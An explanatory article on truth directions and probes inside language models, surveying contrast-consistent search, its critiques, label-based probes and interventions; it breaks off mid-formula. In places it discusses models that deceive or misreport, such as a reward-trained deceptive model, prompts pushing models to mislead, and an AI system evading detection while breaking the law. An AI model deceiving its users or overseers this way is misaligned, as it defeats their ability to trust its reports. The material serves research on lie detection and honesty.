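# Truth representations inside language models and their use for honest outputs

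## What it means for a language model to represent truth

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A truth representation is a pattern in a model's internal computations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Since about 2022, researchers have searched for such patterns, mostly with simple classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input. They have tried to use these patterns to detect lies and make outputs more honest, but they still disagree about whether the patterns should be called truth representations.

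### Why look inside the model

Asking a language model a question is an unreliable way to learn what it has worked out, because training does not reward truth itself. A model that learns to imitate human text also learns the misconceptions in it, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, but raters can only reward what looks right to them, so they may rate an error they cannot detect as highly as a true answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix it. They also expect training to produce internal representations related to truth, because truth is useful for many tasks. If so, a model's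 output can be false while its internal state represents the correct answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with a toy case. An AI system guarding a diamond correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing it, but this will happen only because a thief is going to tamper with the camera. The system's prediction must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report the tampering, not just what a person watching the camera would conclude.

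Some critics hold that a language model cannot represent truth because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans evolved to track the truth about at least some things. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply shows only that models could represent truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that models do not.

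### Activations, directions and probes

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in real models it has thousands of entries. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

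Information flows only forwards through the text, so an activation early in a sentence cannot reflect how the sentence ends. Researchers studying how a model treats a whole statement therefore tend to read the activation at the statement's last token, often the full stop.

An activation with three entries is a point in three-dimensional space, and one with thousands of entries is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that models sometimes encode a concept along a single direction, though the encoding can also take more complicated shapes. A truth direction is one along which the activations for true and false statements separate. The dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, measures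 how far an activation lies along a direction.

A linear probe is a classifier that rests on this score. Burns and colleagues use the standard form:

p = σ(θ · h + b)

Here h is the activation, θ is the direction, b is a constant offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. It maps a score of 0 to 0.5, large positive scores to values near 1, and large negative scores to values near 0.

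Take an invented model whose activations have three entries. Suppose that "Paris is in France" produces h = (1.5, 2.0, 0.4), that "Paris is in Spain" produces h = (−1.5, −2.0, 0.4), and that someone has fitted a probe with θ = (0.5, 1.0, 0) and b = 0. The scores are:

- "Paris is in France": (0.5 × 1.5) + (1.0 × 2.0) + (0 × 0.4) = 2.75, and σ(2.75) ≈ 0.94
- "Paris is in Spain": (0.5 × −1.5) + (1.0 × −2.0) + (0 × 0.4) = −2.75, and σ(−2.75) ≈ 0.06

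The probe assigns a 94% probability of truth to the true sentence and 6% to the false one. The third entry, which might encode that the topic is geography, is the same for both sentences, and the probe gives it no weight.

Fitting a probe means choosing θ and b. With labelled statements, researchers adjust them until the probe's probabilities match the labels. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, instead looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite values. Neither method changes the model, and both give the probe the activation without the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

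### Truthful and honest

An output is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it matches what the model itself represents as true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, state these properties, and a third that links them, as implications that should hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
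- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but a single output can easily be truthful or honest without being both. For example, a model whose training text ends shortly before an election may later name as president the person who has since lost office. If the model internally represents that answer as true, the output is honest but not truthful. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" because its prompt pushes it to mislead the user. That output is truthful by luck, but dishonest.

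Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often read tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty, so a model that has merely learned more facts looks more honest. The distinction also matters for training. Evans and colleagues warn that a training process that rewards a false statement and also enforces honesty creates pressure on the system to believe the falsehood. If the system does come to believe it, comparing its output with its internal state would not reveal the problem.

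Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only when it differs from the model's belief and is intended to make the receiver accept it as true. A model that writes a villain's lines in a story may represent them as false without deceiving anyone, and it's unclear whether a detector of known falsehoods should flag them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat that ambiguity as one of the main obstacles to labelling examples of deception. A truth direction by itself carries no information about intent. Some researchers look for a separate honesty direction that distinguishes a model acting honestly from the same model acting dishonestly.

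### The truth of a statement and its neighbours

The word "true" also needs a narrower definition. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) restricts it to the truth or falsehood of declarative factual statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and sets aside several related notions.

Answering a question correctly is different from making a true statement. "France" is a correct answer to "What country is Paris in?", but the question and answer together aren't a statement and have no truth value. A probe fitted to right and wrong answers might detect whether an answer fits its question, which may not be the same internal feature as the truth of a standalone sentence.

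A model can comply with a prompt by stating something false. If a prompt demands a wrong answer and the model outputs "Paris is in Egypt", a probe that tracks whether the model is doing what the prompt asks would give a high value, while a probe for truth should give a low one.

Probability is the property most easily confused with truth, because language models compute it and true sentences are often more probable than false ones. With negation, however, the more probable sentence can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, because the two names occur together so often. A set of statements that includes negations can therefore reveal that a probe detects probability instead of truth.

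Marks and Tegmark do not try to separate truth from being uncontroversial or widely believed, since all their statements are simple and settled.

### What an accurate probe leaves open

For a third sentence, "Paris is not in France", the invented model's activation is h = (−1.5, 2.0, 0.4). The probe's score is −0.75 + 2.0 = 1.25, and σ(1.25) ≈ 0.78, so it labels a false statement as true. In this model, the first entry of the activation tracks truth, while the second tracks whether the two names often occur together. The two entries rise and fall together among the affirmative sentences, so a probe can use either one without making a mistake. The direction (1, 0, 0) would classify all three sentences correctly, but nothing in the first two favours it.

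Adding negations to the data fixes this error, but other properties that coincide with truth are much harder to separate from it. Researchers can reliably label only statements whose truth is settled, which excludes claims such as "humans have free will". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that among settled statements, truth correlates with being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. Christiano and colleagues describe the most worrying case, in which training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the same evidence. The two differ only where people would be fooled, which is where a direct translator is most needed. They give identical answers on every example that people label correctly, so accuracy on those examples cannot show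 which one training has produced.

A probe may also detect information in an activation that no later computation in the model uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation along the probe's direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected. They call the same operation steering when they use it to control outputs. A successful intervention still doesn't show that the direction is the model's full representation of the concept, because, as Barez and colleagues caution, a model may represent one concept in several places and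 shapes at once.

Philosophers also disagree about what a belief is. On a representational view, a system believes something only if some internal structure represents it. Smith and colleagues prefer a functional view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict the system's behavior. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief but would not be required, so failing to find a truth direction would not prove that a model has no beliefs.

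### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The standards suit the unusual case where researchers can inspect everything inside a system but have little behaviour to use as evidence. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but this doesn't work with a language model because it cannot collect winnings.

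Accuracy requires that the values a probe reads off be mostly correct on questions the model should know the answer to, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If its supposed beliefs were mostly false and it still performed well, they would not explain its performance. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, but rejected this as too hard to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe. Testing for accuracy also cannot distinguish truth from a property that accompanies it throughout the test data, which is the coincidence problem.

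Coherence means that the values fit together as beliefs should. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the invented probe gives 0.94 for "Paris is in France" and 0.78 for "Paris is not in France", which add up to 1.72. The probe should also give the same value to two wordings of the same fact, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should work on logical combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". This standard has the advantage of needing no answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must still add up to 1. Coherence alone is a weak standard, however. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many things other than the model's beliefs are also coherent, including what most Westerners believe.

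Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A representation fails this requirement if a direction gives high scores to true statements about cities but low scores to true statements about numbers, because the decoder has to know the subject before it can interpret the score. The requirement is pragmatic, since probes are meant to find answers in areas where nobody has labels, and without uniformity there is no reason to trust them there. A model that tracked truth with a different mechanism for each topic could still, in some sense, have beliefs. What counts as uniform may change as tools improve. For example, if the truth of compound sentences appeared at later layers than the truth of simple ones, a method that predicted the right layer could still be uniform.

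A representation meets the use criterion if the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, when computing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a prompt about leaving the house in the rain, with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose an intervention pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Use is hard to test for truth because output depends on goals as well as beliefs. Changing a noun's representation from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are", but there is no such fixed prediction for truth, since a model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both do better with accurate beliefs and use them for opposite purposes.

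Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should hold steady or change over time. This matters for lie detection because researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation, then count a contradiction in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues object that the new context may have changed the belief. For example, a prompt might state that the model is a rival company's model. If the model then identifies itself that way, it may be lying, playing a part, or reporting what it now represents as true.

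## Finding a truth direction without labels

A probe fitted to people's labels may learn to predict what people would say, so Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search to fit a probe without labels. The method relies instead on coherence, using the constraint that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right answers to a question such as "Are cats mammals?"

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

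The method starts from a set of unlabeled yes-no questions. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to form a contrast pair. One text is true and the other false, but the data doesn't show which. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because only one text is true. The difference in wording is large but irrelevant to truth. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, then does the same with the "No" activations. Both groups then have the same mean, so they can no longer be told apart by their means. The subtraction should preserve the difference due to truth as long as "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

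A linear probe of the usual form, p = σ(θ · h + b), then turns the two activations into two probabilities of truth, p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

- consistency loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))²
- confidence loss = min(p+, p−)²

Suppose p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is 0.05.

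A useless probe can minimise either loss on its own. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a consistency loss of zero, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but it gives both answers the same score, and its confidence loss is 0.25. A probe that outputs 0 for every text has a confidence loss of zero, but it marks both answers to every question as false, and its consistency loss is 1. Both losses reach zero only when one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

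To answer a question, the method averages p+ and 1 − p−, which should be two estimates of the same probability. In the example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

That last step assumes we know which end of the direction means "true", but training doesn't determine this. A probe that outputs 0.9 for every true text and 0.1 for every false one has the same loss as a probe with the two values swapped. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so their evaluation used labels at this point. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end without labels, since joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement.

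### What it achieved

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten datasets, which covered reviews, news topics, reading comprehension, story endings and common sense. They compared it with calibrated zero-shot answers, where the model gets the question without worked examples and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers, shifting the threshold until each answer wins half the time. Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the zero-shot answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe on the same activations. These averages exclude T0, a model whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, about half that of the zero-shot answers.

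Whether the method works when the model's output is wrong matters more than a gain of four points. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models gave about the same answers as before, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. With the same change to the prompts, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

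This is weak evidence that the method can find knowledge that is missing from the model's output. It comes from one model, and a prefix with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual text. The method stayed accurate on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

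### Any feature of the questions can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for any yes/no feature of the questions, some probe reaches the lowest possible loss and answers every question according to that feature. This refutes the justification for the method, which was that few features other than truth are consistent across a statement and its negation.

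The proof uses a probe that tracks a feature of the question, such as whether it mentions cats. If it does, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text. If it doesn't, the outputs are reversed. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is 1 for questions that mention cats and 0 for all others, whatever their correct answers are.

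A second theorem extends this to probes with less extreme outputs. Replacing both outputs for a question with 1 minus their value reverses the probe's answer without changing the loss, so reversing selected answers can turn a given probe into any other classifier. This requires a small change to the confidence loss, which is low when either output is near 0 but not when both are near 1. For example, reversing 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the original confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues instead square the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−, which gives 0.01 in both cases.

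The theorems show that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues say, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can even express them. The consistency loss penalises a feature that is the same in both halves of a pair, because it pushes both scores the same way. A linear probe can therefore track cats in the way the proof requires only if the activations contain a direction for the combination of topic and final word, with high values for "cats, Yes" and "no cats, No". But the theorems do mean that the loss alone gives no reason to expect training to find truth rather than another feature. If training does find truth, something else must favour it, such as how prominent truth is in the activations, and only experiments can show whether that happens.

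### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. The task was to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search did well with ordinary prompts. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly, though others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

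Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a marker, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. They may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the results fit equally well if the probes only detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

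In a third set-up, the prompt gave examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. It did not state her view of the new text being tested. Almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies while doing well on other topics.

The effects were weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions. Alice's opinion misled the probes there only when it was repeated several times. Supervised probes worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answer, but the distractions had made something else easier to find.

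### Does the consistency loss do any work?

Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, does not use consistency. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair and got 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point less than with their own method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They concluded that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and rather little from the consistency condition.

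In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed the confidence loss and the consistency loss in turn. On five datasets where the full method was 87% to 100% accurate, the confidence loss alone reached 81% to 100%, while the consistency loss alone reached only 60% to 70%. They argue that a probe can produce confident outputs only along a direction where activations vary a lot. Without the confidence loss, the probe settles on directions where activations hardly vary, and opposite values there mean little.

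But principal component analysis does not always work as well as contrast-consistent search. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the full stop instead of at the answer word, the accuracy of principal component analysis fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where contrast-consistent search reached 92% to 98%. The truth direction was still present, but as the second or fourth component. They therefore propose looking for directions along which the two halves of a pair are opposite, relative to how much the activations vary. Standard linear algebra solves this exactly, without random starting values, and ranks all candidate directions.

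The ranking also helps explain why contrast-consistent search does little better than guessing on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The top-ranked direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, while the second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. This supports the critique using a dataset to which nobody had deliberately added a distraction.

### Removing the distraction

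Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how a word like "Banana", which appears in both halves of a pair, can still produce a direction that satisfies the consistency loss. The model may represent the combination of two features along a separate direction. In an invented example, one entry of the activation responds to the answer word, and responds more strongly in "Banana" prompts. The table gives this entry's value before and after the usual subtraction of group means, which are 1 and −1.

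| | "Banana" prompts | "Shed" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text with "positive" | 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 |
| Text with "negative" | −1.5 → −0.5 | −0.5 → 0.5 |

After the subtraction, the two halves of every pair have opposite values, as the loss requires, and the sign depends only on the random word.

Their remedy, cluster normalisation, sorts the pairs into clusters and then subtracts the means within each cluster. To find the clusters, it averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out both truth and the answer word, and runs a clustering algorithm on the averages. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts land in separate clusters, every value in the table becomes 0, which removes the distraction.

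On Mistral-7B, a smaller open-weight model, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% in the random-word test, where a supervised probe reached 94%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. The accuracy of principal component analysis rose by 30 points in the random-word test but by only one point in the Alice test. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction effects overall than Farquhar and colleagues had, and could not reproduce the experiment with Alice's dislike of capitalism on any of three models.

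Cluster normalisation doesn't solve the deeper problem of distinguishing the model's own knowledge from other beliefs it represents. When the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful "Professor Smith", accuracy on a set of tricky claims was 76%, compared with about 66% for a plain prompt, and the normalisation made no difference. It's unclear which of the two prompts brings out what the model itself represents as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist whatever method is used, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs are coherent too. They think there would be many such features, whereas Burns had suggested there would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge.

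### Models that err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which a model gives a wrong output even though it has learned the right answer. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as true for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, as in "32 + 45 = 87".

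In the hardest version of the test, Mallen and colleagues fit a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one that detected the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% without the shift to harder questions. Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis each recovered 54% on the hard questions.

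These results count against the strongest reading of the critique, since both label-free methods found a direction that still tracked truth where the model's output did not. The label-free probes also rarely switched to predicting the model's output when fitted on later layers, an advantage over supervised probes, which sometimes did.

But in this test the label-free methods had trained only on Alice's easy questions, which people could have labelled anyway. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the data, as the methods' inventors intended, contrast-consistent search recovered only 15% of the gap and principal component analysis 36%. This may be because mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts adds another prominent difference, much like "Banana" and "Shed". With labels, a mixture can help. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that learned through rewards to deceive. A probe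 trained with labels on both honest and deceptive contexts separated true from false perfectly at the final layer.

### From directions to labels

Some researchers still build on the original method. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it to measure how robust a model's knowledge is. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation, an algorithm that searches for a set of true/false labels instead of a direction. It looks for labels that fit together according to the model, then trains the model further on them.

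A good set of labels has to be mutually predictable, which means that the model assigns a high probability to each label after seeing all the other labelled examples. It must also contain few contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that both count as true. The search goes as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and add the label that the model finds most probable, given the rest.
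3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if the overall score improves. If the score drops, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on labels from an outside source and of contrast-consistent search. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the task in Alpaca is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

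| Task | Coherence search | Training on provided labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 53.0% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the new method trains the model further, while the old one leaves the model unchanged and fits a single direction at one layer. The new method makes the model's answers more accurate but provides no separate reading of its internal state to check them against, so it cannot serve as a lie detector in the way a truth direction might.

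*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and shows that the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description under that prior. The process as a whole is therefore only partly unsupervised, since the prior comes from a vast amount of human text.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It rules out arbitrary labels, but any concept prominent in the model could pass the test. They also show that the search can miss a concept that isn't prominent. When they defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the search did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model ties a poem's quality to the sun.

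In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether methods for finding truth pick out other prominent concepts instead when the data is more realistic. The methods were contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis, probes fitted to easy labelled examples, and a procedure that uses the model's own labels as examples in the next round of prompts. This last procedure was their closest substitute for Wen and colleagues' full algorithm, which they did not run; it has similar accuracy and takes less compute.

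Adding a note that a character agreed with a solution to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that a feature's prominence determines whether a method finds it. When the prompt asked whether political claims were factually correct, all but one type of method still gave answers that matched each claim's political leaning better than its truth. The exception combined many principal components, but doing so did not reliably help elsewhere.

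Contrast-consistent search performed markedly worse when trained only on correct solutions but, surprisingly, not when trained only on incorrect ones. The methods were also overconfident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, the methods often gave the value judgements scores about as extreme as those for the mathematics.

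The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that someone using the same methods to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people could not notice would not have those answers, and might learn of a failure only after it had done serious damage.

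## Finding a truth direction from labelled statements

Labels determine which end of a direction means "true", and training on them doesn't reward a probe for detecting a random word such as "Banana". But the probe can still learn some other property that the true statements share. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tried to limit this risk by testing their probe only on topics that were not in its training data.

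Like Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell expected training to make models represent truth, because whether a statement is true affects what text is likely to follow it. For example, a text is more likely to turn to old misconceptions after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after "The Earth orbits the sun". To test whether models represent truth, they collected 6,084 short statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. One true statement was "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and they made it false by replacing the 1 with 34, the value from another row.

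Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not produce a single direction. They trained it on statements from five topics and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best of the five language model layers they tried, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. When they instead gave OPT-6.7b a few worked examples and asked it whether each statement was true, its accuracy was about 54%.

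The classifier also measured more than a sentence's probability. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier gave the first a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.62. The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that the model had written, reaching 64% at best. Moving the threshold for "true" raised this to 71%.

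### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on the larger LLaMA-30b and then tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of its accuracy across three layers.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
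| Negated statements, with their originals and the other topic's negations in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Scores well below 50% mean the classifier tended to label true negated statements false and false ones true, as a probe would if it tracked whether words often occur together.

Contrast-consistent search did no better, with an accuracy between 50% and 57% on pairs made of a statement and its negation. In two of the three layers, the probes gave affirmative statements an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average of at most 0.04, so they were just detecting the word "not". Subtracting each group's mean was supposed to remove the effect of that word, but it didn't.

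Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations in the training data would probably produce better probes. But the coincidence problem would remain, because such a probe could still track "true and commonly believed" or "true and verifiable". Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Azaria and Mitchell label "Humans have five senses" as true, which is debatable, and on such items a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth. Coherence does not rule out such properties either, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P add up to 1.

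They illustrate how a probe's output can differ from the model's own view with the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's answers, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them.

Levinstein and Herrmann still leave open the possibility that models have beliefs. They answer critics such as Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, with the example of an investor who cares only about profit but needs accurate beliefs about companies to make it. Their 2024 paper makes the same argument using evolution. They concede that some environments reward false beliefs, or none at all, so they treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question. Their argument also doesn't settle whether a model's predictions rest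 on anything that counts as a model of the world.

### Simple statements and the mass-mean direction

Marks and Tegmark designed their data with the failure on negations in mind. Each dataset uses one fixed sentence pattern, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Other datasets contain negations of these statements, comparisons of numbers, or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". The negations separate truth from probability, because truth correlates with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text at 0.85 among the affirmative city statements but at −0.63 among the negated ones. Another dataset contains no factual claims, only text that ends in either a likely or an unlikely word.

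Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether the model labels a statement true or false. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt to label the statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and stored all the activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", replaced one activation at a time with the stored one, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacements changed the output in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the whole prompt, where the model forms its answer. They concluded that the activations at the end of the statement probably store its truth value, and fitted their probes to those activations.

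The usual way of fitting a linear probe to labels is called logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark propose something simpler, the mass-mean direction:

θ = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements)

The two methods can disagree when the model encodes a second feature along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction. In a hypothetical model whose activations have two entries, truth adds (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. Another feature, such as whether the topic is familiar, adds (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

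| | Familiar topic | Unfamiliar topic |
|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
| False | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) |

The mean of the true activations is (1, 0) and the mean of the false ones is (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which the model encodes truth. But it classifies badly here, because a true statement on an unfamiliar topic and a false one on a familiar topic both score 0. Logistic regression tilts towards (1, −1), which gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1.

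The tilt is a problem when researchers add the direction to a model's activations, because it changes familiarity as well as truth. Adding the untilted direction (2, 0) to (0, 1), the activation of a false statement on a familiar topic, gives (2, 1), the activation of a true statement on a familiar topic. Adding the tilted direction (1, −1) instead gives (1, 0), which is closer to true but also halfway from familiar to unfamiliar. When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark classify statements with a mass-mean probe corrected for overlapping features. This correction restores the tilt, but they keep the original direction for interventions.

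### Transfer and intervention

Probes on the larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, transferred well. Those trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding negated city statements to the training data mainly helped on other negated statements. Mass-mean probes transferred about as well as logistic regression on these two models, but less well on the 7B model. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the probable statements tended to be false, so the successful probes must have used something besides probability.

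To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two Spanish vocabulary statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third to label. While the model ran, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

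Their measure, the normalized indirect effect, starts from D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements pushed towards truth:

effect = (D after the intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

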